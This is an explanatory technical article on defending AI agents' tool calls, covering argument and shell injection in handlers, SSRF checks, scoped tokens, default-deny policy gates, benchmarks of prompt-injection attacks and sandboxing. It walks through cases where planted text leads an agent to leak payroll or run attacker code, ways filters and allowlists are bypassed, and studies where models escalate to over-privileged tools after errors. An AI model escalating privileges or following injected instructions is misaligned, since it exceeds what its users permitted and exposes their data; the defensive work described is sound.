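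The executor has to treat every argument as untrusted input, even when someone has approved the call. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, states the rule in *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* (2025) as "Treat the model as any other user". Anyone who can influence what the model reads may influence the arguments it writes, so a tool gives that person indirect access to the program behind it. Most of the checks that web developers already run on form input also work on arguments written by a model.

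The executor should do this check because an approver usually doesn't know which program will receive the value. Characters that are harmless in the text of an email can act as an instruction on a command line.

### How a search pattern becomes an option

Many tools pass their work to an existing command-line program, which is usually faster and better tested than new code. Suppose `search_files` uses `grep`, a standard program that finds text in files. A careless *handler*, the part of the executor that carries out one tool, would put the agent's two arguments straight into the command:

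```
grep -r -v invoices/2026
```

The handler adds `-r` so that `grep` searches a folder and everything in it. Because `-v` begins with a hyphen, `grep` treats it as an *option*, an instruction that changes how the program works, and not as the search text the developer expected. This option makes `grep` return the lines that do *not* match. `grep` then takes the next value, `invoices/2026`, as the text to look for. No folder is left in the command, so `grep` searches the folder it started in. If that is the company's main folder, the agent receives nearly every line of every text file there, including the payroll.

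This is *argument injection*, in which the called program reads a value meant as data as an option, and so does something else. Two characters repair it:

```
grep -r -- -v invoices/2026
```

By convention, `--` marks the end of the options, so `grep` treats a `-v` that comes after it as the text to find and `invoices/2026` as the path to search.

This error can happen without an attacker. If the employee searches for a credit of "-150", `grep` treats the number as an option to print 150 lines of context around each match. An attacker would look for a more damaging option. MITRE's *CWE-88*, the entry on argument injection in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, lists a fault in the Solaris 10 and 11 operating systems. Their remote-login service treated certain outside input as a valid request to skip authentication, which let people into some accounts.

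MITRE also gives an example of a reasonable check that misses the problem. A developer allows only letters, digits, underscores and hyphens in a filename, which keeps out other folders and extra commands. But a filename can still start with a hyphen, and the program that lists files reads it as an option. MITRE suggests adding the separator `--`, requiring the filename to start with a letter or digit, or doing the work without an outside program. Requiring a letter or digit first would stop the employee from searching for "-v", so the separator suits free text better. The stricter rule is useful for programs that don't recognise the separator.

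*Shell injection* is a related error that occurs because a shell gives some characters a special meaning, such as ending one command and starting another. If the handler inserts the pattern into a command line and passes it to a shell, a pattern containing such a character can start a second program. MITRE's *CWE-78* gives the example of a program that looks up a host name supplied by the user, who can add another command after the name.

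Avoiding the shell prevents shell injection but not argument injection, in which the called program itself misinterprets a value. MITRE's examples include a Python tool that built Git commands. Its developers had prevented shell injection, but the tool still accepted values with a leading hyphen, which Git could treat as options and which might let an attacker run code.

### A safe handler for `search_files`

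A safe handler starts with a *schema*, a description of the arguments the tool accepts:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "pattern": { "type": "string", "minLength": 1, "maxLength": 200 },
    "folder":  { "type": "string", "minLength": 1, "maxLength": 300 }
  },
  "required": ["pattern", "folder"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The handler then checks the call against the schema, checks the values, and only afterwards runs the program. In Python, it could look like this:

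```python
BASE    = Path("/srv/office")
ALLOWED = (BASE / "invoices").resolve(strict=True)

def search_files(args):
    jsonschema.validate(args, SCHEMA)            # fields, types, lengths
    pattern = args["pattern"]
    if not pattern.isprintable():                # no line breaks or control characters
        raise Refused("pattern contains control characters")

    folder = (BASE / args["folder"]).resolve(strict=True)
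    if not folder.is_relative_to(ALLOWED):
        raise Refused("folder is outside the permitted area")

    result = subprocess.run(
        ["/usr/bin/grep", "-r", "-n", "-F", "--", pattern, str(folder)],
        shell=False, capture_output=True, text=True, timeout=10)
    if result.returncode not in (0, 1):          # 0 = found, 1 = nothing found
        raise Refused("search failed")
    return result.stdout
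```

The first line of the function rejects missing fields, wrong types and fields that the schema doesn't name. JSON Schema, the standard format for such schemas, accepts extra fields unless the developer sets `additionalProperties` to false. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends setting it to false for tools that take no arguments. Extra fields are harmless in the handler above, which uses only two fields, but they can be harmful in a handler that forwards everything it receives to a library, because the model could set something the developer never meant to expose.

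The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), describes a similar problem with a declared field. An attacker could use a mathematics tool's "context" argument to make the tool read or write files, even though the mathematical input and output looked valid. The agency therefore advises developers to check arguments against a schema, expected ranges, and the setting in which the program will use them.

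#### Lists and ranges

After checking the form of the arguments, the executor should check their values. MITRE recommends that developers "accept known good", meaning that they list what is allowed and refuse the rest. For free text such as a search pattern, the handler can limit only the length and the kinds of character. These limits still matter because an empty pattern matches every line. `grep` also treats a line break as the start of another pattern, so a pattern that ends in a line break may match every line too.

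The executor can set tighter limits for the other two tools. It can require a whole number within the range of existing records for `delete_record`, and compare the recipient with a list for `send_file`. Checking only that the recipient is a well-formed email address would be much weaker, as a fault in the mail library PHPMailer showed in 2016. The library validated the sender's address before passing it to a mail program. But a well-formed address may contain spaces, and the mail program could treat the text after a space as extra options, including options that wrote a file or started a program.

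MITRE also recommends checking related fields together. The auditor may be a permitted recipient, and the agent may be allowed to send the payroll file to the payroll bureau, but the executor should still refuse to send that file to the auditor. A list of permitted file and recipient pairs would block this transfer, which separate lists of files and recipients would allow.

#### The path

Many different paths can lead to the same folder. A path can begin in `invoices`, go up one level and end in `payroll`. It can also pass through a *symbolic link*, a directory entry that points somewhere else. The handler therefore calls `resolve` to follow the links and upward steps to the real location, then tests that location. If it tested the path before resolving it, it could approve a different location from the one it goes on to use. MITRE's general rule is to decode a value and put it in standard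 form before validating it.

The test should also compare whole folder names, as the function `is_relative_to` does. A check that only looks at whether one string starts with another would accept `/srv/office/invoices-private`, because it starts with `/srv/office/invoices`.

The path check still leaves two gaps. It covers only the folder where the search begins, and a symbolic link inside that folder might lead outside the permitted area. GNU `grep`, the common version, ignores such links with `-r` but follows them with `-R`, so using `-R` in the handler can defeat the check. Someone might also replace the folder with a link between the check and the search. An agent with a writing tool may have the permission to change files there that this requires, so a sandbox is a useful second barrier.

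#### The command

The handler gives `subprocess.run` a list of values instead of one command string, so each value reaches `grep` as a single argument, whatever spaces or punctuation it contains. With `shell=False`, no shell interprets the values first. This is Python's default, but stating it makes an accidental change easier to notice. The `-F` option makes `grep` treat the pattern as plain text instead of a regular expression, and `--` prevents argument injection.

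#### Refusing when a check fails

The handler fails closed because each failed check raises an error before the search starts. `resolve(strict=True)` also raises an error if the folder doesn't exist. A developer could easily undo this by logging the errors and letting the search continue.

If `grep` cannot read some of the files during the search, it exits with a code above 1, and the handler reports a failure. If the handler returned an empty result instead, the agent might tell the employee that there are no voided invoices.

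The MCP specification says that servers should report validation errors in the tool's result so that the model can correct its arguments and try again. This helps with mistakes such as a misspelt folder name. But the errors also show an attacker which attempts fail, so the message should name the broken rule without listing other folders. The specification also requires servers to limit how often a client can call a tool, which slows repeated guessing.

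### Database queries

SQL, the language of most databases, has the same problem. Suppose the office adds a tool that finds invoices by supplier. If its handler builds the query by joining strings, a search for "O'Brien Ltd" fails, because the apostrophe ends the supplier's name early and the database tries to read the rest as SQL. An attacker can add their own SQL commands in the same way.

OWASP's remedy is a *parameterised query*, in which the developer writes the query in advance and supplies the value separately:

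```python
db.execute("SELECT id, total FROM invoices WHERE supplier = ?", (supplier,))
```

The database treats whatever replaces the question mark as data, so the apostrophe is just a character in a name. The separator has roughly the same effect for `grep`. But a parameter can stand only for a value, not for the name of a table or column. If the agent may choose how to sort the results, the handler should translate its choice using a fixed list, such as "date" or "total", and never copy the model's text into the query.

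Parameters offer no protection when the model writes the entire query, because the developer has no separate value to pass as a parameter. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a user asks a chat tool to delete every table in a database, the model writes a valid query that does so, and the application runs it. The developer can replace the tool with a few prepared queries, or give the tool a database account that cannot delete anything.

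Nor does a parameterised query decide whether a deletion is right. A safe handler for `delete_record` will delete invoice 4472 as reliably as 4471.

### Web requests

A tool that fetches web pages is vulnerable to *server-side request forgery*. MDN's *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* explains that the request comes from the server, which can usually reach more than an outsider can. If the office agent had a tool `fetch_page(url)`, a supplier's note could cause the agent to call it with a valid web address on the company's internal network.

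As with a file path, the handler has to check where the address leads. The strictest approach is to allow only named sites, and OWASP (2024) recommends comparing the target of an outgoing request with such a list. An agent that does research on the open web can't work from a short list, so its handler needs a more general procedure:

1. Accept only the web's own protocols, since some address formats refer to local files.
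2. Look up the numerical network addresses for the host name, and refuse if the lookup fails.
3. Refuse unless *every* address returned is on the public internet. Nette's *SSRF Protection*, the documentation of a web framework, requires this because one name can have several addresses.
4. Connect to one of the addresses just checked, without looking up the name again.
5. Disable redirects, or repeat all the checks for each one.

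The fourth step stops an attacker who controls a domain from returning a public address for the check and an internal one a moment later for the download. The fifth is necessary because a harmless public page can redirect the request to an internal one. Separate guidance from dipsylala for Python developers adds an explicit check for the internal address at which cloud providers offer information to their own machines. The general test for public addresses already excludes this address, but the explicit check is there so that later developers understand the danger.

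These checks protect the internal network from the agent, but they don't prevent it from leaking data to the outside. A public destination can still belong to an attacker, and the web address itself can carry stolen data.

### Why a list of safe commands fails

Many coding agents let the model write a command instead of having a separate handler for each task. They compare the program's name with a list of programs that can run without approval. The list typically includes `find`, `grep` and `git`, which developers use often, mostly to look at files.

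A command's name gives little information about what it will do. Common programs have options that write to a file or start another program, usually for good reasons. For example, a search program may let the user pass each file it finds to a second program. A list that permits the search program then also permits the second program, even if it isn't listed. The allow-rules for Python in Claude Code are an extreme case.

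In October 2025, the security company Trail of Bits reported in *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* that it had run code of its choice through three popular agents, each time with one prompt and without the human approval meant to prevent this.

Trail of Bits considers it impractical for a developer to block the dangerous options. Blocking all options would make the programs nearly useless, and blocking only some requires the developer to know what each option does. The usual programs have hundreds of options between them, and updates can add more. Public catalogues list hundreds of legitimate programs that an attacker can use in this way.

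Commands can also be dangerous in combination. If one permitted command can write a file and another can run it, checking each command separately may not reveal the danger. Trail of Bits recommends that the agent ask the user again when a series of calls looks suspicious, though that depends on software recognising the series as suspicious.

### Why text filters fail

A text filter searches the command for forbidden words or patterns before the executor runs it. This fails because the filter interprets the text differently from the software that will act on it. A shell joins pieces of quoted text, replaces variables with their values and interprets escape codes before it determines which program to start. The program may then decode its arguments again. A forbidden name might appear only after these steps, when the filter has already checked the text.

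To be reliable, a pattern filter for shell commands would have to reproduce exactly every step by which a command is processed, for every program and version in use. CERT/CC's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) warns that attackers can get past the pattern filter in MS-Agent, a framework for building agents, and run any command with the agent's privileges.

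A filter also blocks harmless work. One that forbids the word "delete" would reject the employee's search for invoices marked "deleted", even though the word is only data there, because the filter matches characters regardless of their role. The handler for `search_files` avoids this problem by putting the pattern in its own place in the argument list, after the separator, so the pattern is treated as data whatever words it contains.

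MITRE still considers lists of forbidden inputs useful for detecting attacks. An unusual command can raise an alert or be logged even if the filter is too unreliable to determine whether the command should run.

### Sandbox, handler or command list

Trail of Bits ranks the three common designs for agents that run commands:

1. A sandbox is the most effective, because it limits what a command can reach even when nobody foresaw what the command would do.
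2. A dedicated handler comes next. The developer can check the input in one place and reuse the code that does so, but has to write that code correctly.
3. A list of safe commands is the weakest, because the developer has to anticipate every option of every program on it.

Handlers can also allow argument injection. Trail of Bits describes some that put the model's value directly into the command without a separator, as in the first `grep` command above. If developers can't use a sandbox, the company recommends handlers that use the separator and no shell. If they can't do that either, it recommends cutting the command list drastically and checking the remaining commands against the public catalogues.

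The ranking reflects Trail of Bits' experience auditing agents, and no experiment has compared the three designs on the same attacks. The company believes argument injection is common in agents that run commands, but three products are too few to show how common. It did not name them because their developers were still handling the reports. The reasoning behind the ranking doesn't depend on how common the attack is, because a mistake in a handler or a command list can give the attacker everything the agent's account can reach, while a sandbox still limits the damage.

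For other tools, I would not put the sandbox first. `send_file` has to reach the mail server, so a sandbox must let it connect, and the connection looks the same whether the file is going to the auditor or to a stranger. The handler can compare the recipient with its list of allowed recipients, so an office agent that sends files needs this check with or without a sandbox. Trail of Bits' ranking makes sense for the danger it was concerned with, which was attackers running code on the user's machine.

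### What a strict schema guarantees

Some model providers can now enforce a tool's schema while the model is writing. According to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, marking a tool as strict guarantees that the arguments match its schema. A language model writes its output in small pieces, choosing each from many candidates. In strict mode, the provider's software removes every candidate that would break the schema.

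According to Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models*, a model without strict mode might write the text "2" where the tool needs the number 2, or leave out a required field. Strict mode prevents these common faults and stops the model from adding fields when the schema forbids them. The executor then has fewer malformed calls to refuse, and the agent spends less time on retries.

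Strict mode guarantees only the form of the call. It would have allowed the search that returned the payroll, because `-v` is a valid string. If the schema for `send_file` lists the permitted recipients, strict mode can exclude any other address, but it can't check whether the employee wanted the auditor to have a particular file.

The executor can't rely on strict mode's guarantee, because it receives only the finished call. That call looks the same if it comes from a host that didn't use strict mode, or from an attacker who connected to the server without a model. Anthropic's strict mode also supports only part of JSON Schema, so it may not enforce every limit in the developer's schema. The handler therefore has to validate the arguments again, which takes one line of code.

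Even a perfect handler checks only whether a call is safe to carry out as written. If the employee may send the totals to either of two auditors, the supplier's note can lead the agent to choose the wrong one, and the call will still pass every check in the handler.

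## How can an agent be given only the authority its task needs?

A handler's limits usually stay the same from task to task, so the office agent can search the invoice folder and write to every permitted recipient even when the employee has asked for neither. Least privilege would tighten those limits to fit each task.

Suppose she now writes, "Delete invoice 4471, it's a duplicate, then send the auditor the 2026 totals." To do this, the agent must read one folder, delete one record and send one file. If it has authority to do only that, the supplier's note may still mislead the model, but most of the calls an attacker would want will fail.

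### Five levels of authority

A designer can limit the agent's authority at five levels:

| What the limit covers | Limit for this task |
|---|---|
| Which tools the model can see | `search_files`, `send_file` and `delete_record`, but not the company's payment tool |
| Whether this step may call a tool | `send_file` only after the deletion, when the totals are correct |
| Which arguments are allowed | Record 4471, the file of totals, the auditor's address |
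| How much data returns | Invoice numbers, suppliers and amounts, without bank details |
| What a sub-agent inherits | For a helper that adds up the amounts, read access to the invoice folder and nothing else |

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) treats every visible tool as temporary authority. An agent that only has to summarise an email does not need a tool for sending one. If the host hides that tool and the email contains an instruction to forward the message, the agent sees no tool for doing so. The executor must also refuse calls to hidden tools, because an attacker can make the model write the name of a tool that the host never showed it.

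Their system also hides a risky tool from the agent unless the task needs it next and a trusted fact, such as the user's confirmation of a recipient, authorises it. On their benchmark, this stopped every injected call to a hidden high-risk tool. But the defence failed when injected text could set the trusted facts.

Many agents load *skills*, ready-made packages of instructions and code for a type of task. Limits on steps matter here too, because a skill may do more than the user's request requires. *SkillScope* (2026) found excess privileges in 6,590 of 68,312 skills in public use, or 9.6%.

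Many developers limit an agent's authority only by choosing its tools. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, and found that all three let developers choose an agent's tools, but by default none of them authorises each call with its actual arguments. An agent given a tool to delete record 4471 can therefore use it to delete any other record.

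Limiting how much data each search returns reduces what a later leak can contain, but an agent can still accumulate far more by making a hundred searches that each stay within the limit. Surapani and colleagues list limits on this accumulated access among the main unsolved problems in agent authorization.

One proposed rule is that authority should only shrink as it passes from the user to an agent and on to a sub-agent. The main agent's model often proposes what authority the sub-agent receives, so an attacker who controls that model can request more than the sub-agent needs. The coding-agent system in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) therefore limits the authority available for the whole task before the agent reads any project files or tool output. Sub-agents can derive their authority only from within that limit.

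### Do models leave powerful tools alone?

These limits would matter less if models chose the weakest sufficient tool themselves. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested this with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks. In each task the agent has six tools that can each do the job, but three carry more authority than the job needs. To change an employee's manager, for example, the agent can use the normal personnel form or write directly to the employee database. The weaker tools sometimes return temporary errors, such as a lost connection. The benchmark counts a failure if the agent uses one of the more powerful tools before trying every weaker one.

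Six of the eleven models failed in more than 30% of tasks. The worst was the small model Qwen3-8B at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Tool errors caused much of the problem. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 tasks, but switched to one after trying one weaker tool in 13 tasks and after trying two in 35. If `delete_record` timed out, the office agent might well use a general database tool instead if it had one.

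In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tried telling the model how powerful each tool was. They ran the same tasks on eight models and made the first call to each weaker tool fail, while a second call would succeed. In some runs, each tool's description ended with its type of access (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. In others, the system prompt told the model to follow least privilege. Qwen3.5-397B shows the pattern most clearly:

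| What the model received | Used a powerful tool before trying every weaker one | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Least-privilege instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels halved the benchmark's failure rate, but mostly by delaying the agent's use of the powerful tool. The agent tried all three weaker tools, got an error from each, and then used the powerful one, a sequence the benchmark does not count as a failure. The instruction helped more because it also told the model to retry at the same level of privilege. An irrelevant label giving each tool's response time did not reduce the failure rate for any model, so the improvement came from the information about privilege.

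Without any help, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a powerful tool in only 7.9% of tasks, but it finished only 19.9% of all tasks. It usually tried each weaker tool once and then reported the errors, which is often what a user wants from an agent that cannot proceed safely.

Neither study included an attacker, and labels and instructions, like system prompts, are not a security boundary. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend labels as a low-effort addition to enforcement. Removing unnecessary tools is more reliable, though it can make the agent less useful. In one scenario in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026), 40% of runs showed unsafe behaviour, often because the agent used a more powerful tool than it needed. A shorter list of permitted tools eliminated the unsafe behaviour but reduced task success by 10%.

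### A credential for one deletion

The executor needs a credential to delete a record from the accounts service, and the easiest choice is a shared administrator account. The service then accepts any deletion the executor sends, which makes the executor a confused deputy, and the service's log names only the administrator. Microsoft's *least privilege for ai agents identity access and tool binding* (2026) warns that an agent without its own managed identity and narrowly defined roles may reach sensitive data it was not meant to access. A role that only allows deleting invoices would be an improvement, but the executor could still delete any invoice.

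A short-lived token can cover one deletion on behalf of one user. Two extensions to OAuth, the common standard for letting one program act for a user at another service, make this possible.

The first, *Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), lets a program trade one token for another:

1. The employee signs in, and the host receives a token that represents her.
2. The executor sends this token to the authorization server, which issues tokens, together with one that represents the agent. It names the accounts service as the destination.
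3. The authorization server checks both tokens and its own policy, then issues a new token for the accounts service.
4. The new token names the employee as the person whose authority it carries and the agent as the party acting for her.

The standard calls this *delegation*. It also allows *impersonation*, in which the service cannot tell the agent from the user, so delegation gives the company a more useful log.

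An ordinary OAuth token describes its permissions in short strings called *scopes*. A scope such as `records.delete` would typically cover every record. The second extension, *Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), lets a program ask for something more specific in a structured field, `authorization_details`. The contents of the final token could look like this:

```json
{
  "sub": "employee-17",
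  "act": { "sub": "office-agent" },
  "aud": "https://accounts.example.com",
  "exp": 1795169100,
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "accounting_record",
    "actions": ["delete"],
    "identifier": "4471"
  }]
}
```

Here `sub` is the employee, `act` is the agent, `aud` is the service that may accept the token, and `exp` is when the token expires. Under the standard, each service defines its own types, such as `accounting_record`, so the developers of the accounts service have to write the code that enforces these fields.

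| Attempted action | Shared administrator account | Token for this deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Delete record 4471 | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Delete record 4472 | Succeeds | Fails: wrong record |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Succeeds | Fails: wrong action |
| Delete record 4471 next week, after someone restores it | Succeeds | Fails: expired |

The token gives little protection if the executor requests one for whatever record number the model writes, because an attacker who wants to delete record 4472 could then cause the executor to obtain a valid token for it. The number has to come from something the model does not control, such as the employee's approval of this exact call.

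Expiry matters because permissions can accumulate. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call correctly from keeping privileges minimal over a permission's whole lifetime. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) describes how a harmful action can run without an approval prompt because permissions from earlier tasks happen to cover it. Excess permissions are common outside agents too. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) cites a finding that 18.5% of OAuth deployments on the web request scopes they don't need.

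### The same call under a broad and a narrow credential

Submitting the same harmful call under several credentials directly measures what a narrow credential adds. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) did this in 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments. In each scenario, a model read content with a planted instruction and wrote its next call. The test software saved that call, restored the data to its earlier state, and submitted the call unchanged under four conditions. One condition used a broad credential, which was valid but did not restrict the action or the object. The other three conditions restricted both. One of those three also required the sender to prove possession of a private key, and another passed the decision to a separate policy program.

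With the broad credential, harmful calls ran in 8.9% to 37.8% of valid decisions, depending on the model. None ran under the three narrow conditions. The five models, all small enough to run locally, wrote 2,054 calls outside their tasks. With the broad credential, 1,649 of these (80%) succeeded, and the rest failed for other reasons.

The zero harmful calls under narrow credentials follow almost directly from the experiment's design. Hagverdiyev defines a harmful call as one outside a list of permitted actions and objects, and the narrow credentials enforce the same list. A file of totals that also contained raw invoice rows would count as harmless, because the list covers the file's path but not its contents. The experiment therefore shows that the software enforced its lists correctly and that broad credentials let most misled calls do harm. It does not show whether anyone could write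 such lists for real tasks, since the researcher supplied them.

An agent also has to be able to continue after a refusal. After a refusal under the narrow credentials, the models took a safe next step in 54% to 100% of cases, and none of their further calls caused harm. Hagverdiyev did not check whether they finished the task, but a small additional test on six AgentDojo tasks measured completion. Injected attacks succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with the broad credential and none of 24 with the narrow one. The agents completed their task in five runs with the broad credential and six with the narrow one, which is too few to show any effect on usefulness.

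### A gate that denies by default

Many services do not accept such specific tokens. A *policy gate* can apply similar limits to any tool by checking each call before it reaches the executor. For the auditor's file, one rule is enough:

```
allow send_file
    when path      == "invoices/2026/totals.csv"
     and recipient == "auditor@example.com"

deny everything else
```

Suppose the agent tries to send the totals to the auditor. The call meets both conditions of the `send_file` rule, so the gate passes it to the executor. The supplier's note then leads the agent to try to send `payroll.csv` to a stranger. This call meets neither condition, and no other rule permits it, so the gate refuses it. If this were the only rule, the gate would also refuse `delete_record`, which the rule doesn't mention.

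The gate reads neither the supplier's note nor the agent's reasons, so an attacker cannot win it over with better wording.

### How Progent writes and changes its rules

Somebody still has to write the rule for each task. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write the rules while ordinary code enforces them:

1. Before the agent has read anything, a model drafts rules from the user's request and the list of tools.
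2. For each call, the code checks the rules for that tool, applying any that forbid calls before those that allow them. If no rule matches, it refuses.
3. After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and a reminder of the user's task, so it can try another way.
4. After a call has run, a model decides whether the rules may need to change. It decides this without seeing the call's result. If a change may be necessary, it then reads the result and proposes new rules.
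5. A *solver*, a program that settles logical questions exactly, determines whether the new rules would permit any call that the old ones did not.

If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* permits, a new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only when

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Any other change needs approval, even one that removes ten permissions and adds one. The agent's authority can therefore only shrink between approvals.

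This check matters most for open-ended requests. If the employee says "Do what the auditor's email asks", the first policy can safely allow little more than reading that email. The email then asks for the totals, so the agent needs permission to send a file, but an instruction planted in the same mailbox could require the same permission. The solver detects that each request would expand the policy, but it cannot determine which expansion the employee would want. In the researchers' tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so an approver would have had few decisions to make.

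Progent cut the success rate of attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0% when gpt-4o from 2024 was both the agent and the rule writer. On the ASB benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. Progent also helped models with better defences of their own, cutting the AgentDojo rate from 6.8% to 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 4.8% to 0.3% for Meta-SecAlign-70B.

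These results reveal little about the solver, because the researchers had the software approve every expansion automatically to simulate a worst case in which the user agrees to everything. The protection therefore came from the default refusal and from a rule writer that seldom proposed what the attacker wanted. The first policy, with no updates, reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Three kinds of attack aimed at the rule writer raised the success rate only slightly, although a more persistent attacker might find a more effective one.

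No attacks succeeded with manual approval, but the researchers assumed a security-conscious approver who would never accept a malicious recipient. People who answer real approval prompts are often less careful.

Progent also cannot stop an attack that uses only permitted calls. For example, an agent might follow planted text and book the attacker's hotel instead of another suitable one. The researchers excluded two such attacks from their AgentDojo evaluation. On ASB, most successful attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task required.

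In another of the defences tested, a model chose the tools for each task in advance but did not restrict their arguments. This defence allowed more attacks and reduced task completion more, because it could only permit a tool for every purpose or remove it.

### MiniScope and AgenTRIM

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) object to policies that need a security expert to write them and to designs that rely on a language model for confinement. Their system, MiniScope, uses the permissions that online services already offer. Some of these include others; for example, permission to manage a mailbox includes permission to read it. MiniScope uses this ordering to find a small set of permissions for the task. If several sets would work, it picks the one that scores lowest on a formula.

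*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that a task may have no single least permission. Suppose the accounts service offers access either to every field of this year's invoices, including bank details, or to only the amounts for all years. Either is enough to total this year's invoices, and neither contains the other. A formula for choosing between them has to rank the sensitivity of bank details against that of old amounts, and that ranking is really for the company to decide.

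In *AgenTRIM*, Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026) also consider the opposite error, in which an agent fails to use a tool its task requires. Before deployment, AgenTRIM works out what each tool does from its code and records of past runs, so a misleading description has less effect. While the agent works, AgenTRIM limits the tools available at each step and validates the calls. Betser and colleagues report that, in tests on AgentDojo, it substantially reduced successful attacks while task performance stayed high.

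The three systems could complement one another. A service's permissions are often too coarse to stop the payroll leak, since permission to send mail rarely depends on the recipient. Progent's rules can name the recipient, but they depend on a model interpreting the task correctly. AgenTRIM's analysis could provide that model with more accurate descriptions of the tools.

### Who writes the policy?

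The main objection to least privilege is that writing a correct policy is itself hard, because someone has to know what the task needs. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a user who asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing code. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and should have no other access to the account. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the policy has to change, but by now the agent has read text that an attacker may have written. The host could clear the agent's memory and start again with a new policy. That would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

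People make mistakes when they write policies by hand, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes in its criticism of Progent. Models make mistakes too, as Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) found when they tested rules that OpenAI's o1 wrote in AgentSpec, a language for restricting agents. For agents that control a robot or simulated body, the rules were nearly always right when they identified a danger (95.56% precision), but they missed about 29% of dangers (70.96% recall).

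That recall would be unacceptable if the rules were the only protection, because AgentSpec lets an action proceed unless a rule intervenes. Under a policy that denies by default, a missing rule blocks legitimate work, and the more dangerous mistake is a rule that allows too much.

Wrong refusals have a security cost as well, since a user whose agent keeps failing may give it broad permissions to make it work. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) therefore tests each control on a forbidden action and a necessary one together:

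*C* = (1 − *D*) × *A*

*D* is 1 if the forbidden action runs, and *A* is 1 if the necessary action succeeds. A gate scores zero if it refuses everything or allows everything. For the office agent, a suitable pair would be deleting record 4472, which the gate must refuse, and deleting record 4471, which it must allow.

One reply to the objection is to write the policy before the agent reads anything untrusted. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a system that draws up a plan once, from the user's request and the list of tools. Code then compares each call with the plan, and a reasoning model examines only the calls that don't fit. An attacker cannot influence the plan, but the reasoning model can still misjudge the calls it examines.

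Much of a policy also stays the same between tasks. The company can write a few permanent rules by hand, for example that payroll files go only to the payroll bureau. Progent applies such rules first, and its model cannot later write a rule that permits what they forbid. On ASB, hand-written rules reduced successful attacks to zero, though the people who wrote them already knew which tools to trust. The company can also generally allow harmless reads, as the researchers did for AgentDojo, and write detailed rules only for destructive calls.

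These replies work best when the request is specific. If the employee only says "remove the duplicates", a policy can't name the records until the agent has searched for them, so its most important rule would depend on search results that an attacker may have influenced.

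## What does a sandbox stop, and what passes through it?

A handler, a policy gate and a second model all check a call before it runs, which is of limited use when the call runs a program. Suppose the office gives its agent a fourth tool, `run_script(file)`, so that it can total the invoices with a short Python script it writes itself. The argument is a valid path to a permitted file, and any harm would come from what the script does when it runs.

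A sandbox instead limits what the script can reach while it runs, whatever the code tries to do.

### How the limits work

To open a file or a network connection, a program has to send a request to the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, which can deny it. Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands sets the kernel's rules through Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. According to Anthropic's documentation, the rules also cover every process that a command starts. If the agent's script launches a second program, and that program launches a third, all three have the same limits.

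For the network, Claude Code adds a *proxy*, a program that makes connections on behalf of others:

1. The kernel leaves a sandboxed command no route to the outside except through the proxy, which runs outside the sandbox.
2. The command sends the proxy the name of the host it wants to reach.
3. The proxy compares the name with lists of permitted and forbidden destinations. If the name is on neither list, the user usually has to approve it, or the classifier in auto mode.
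4. The proxy looks up the address of a permitted name, and refuses if it leads only to the user's own machine or certain other local addresses.

A program that ignores the proxy cannot connect at all, so the design fails closed.

The file rules and the network rules depend on each other. As Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains, an agent with unrestricted network access could send out any secret file it can read. An agent that could write to any file could tamper with the system and regain network access.

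A sandboxed command still shares the user's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel might let the command escape. So might a program in an ordinary *container*, which has its own set of files but not its own kernel. A *virtual machine* runs a separate kernel, and an attacker who took control of that kernel would still have to break through the software that separates the virtual machine from the host.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a virtual machine in Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work. Code that the agent runs there can access the folder the user selected and a configuration folder, but no other files on the computer. Anthropic doesn't expect office workers to judge shell commands, so it chose a boundary that doesn't depend on their approval. The separation also kept companies' security software from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic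 now provides event logs, but they don't replace live monitoring.

### Why this holds for code the agent writes

An argument check examines only the text of a tool call. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that once a command starts another process, the agent's host cannot see or control what that process does. Attackers exploit this by reaching a restricted tool through a permitted one. An argument check would also miss the harmful code in the hidden-code tests of auto mode, because that code was in a project file and never appeared in a tool call.

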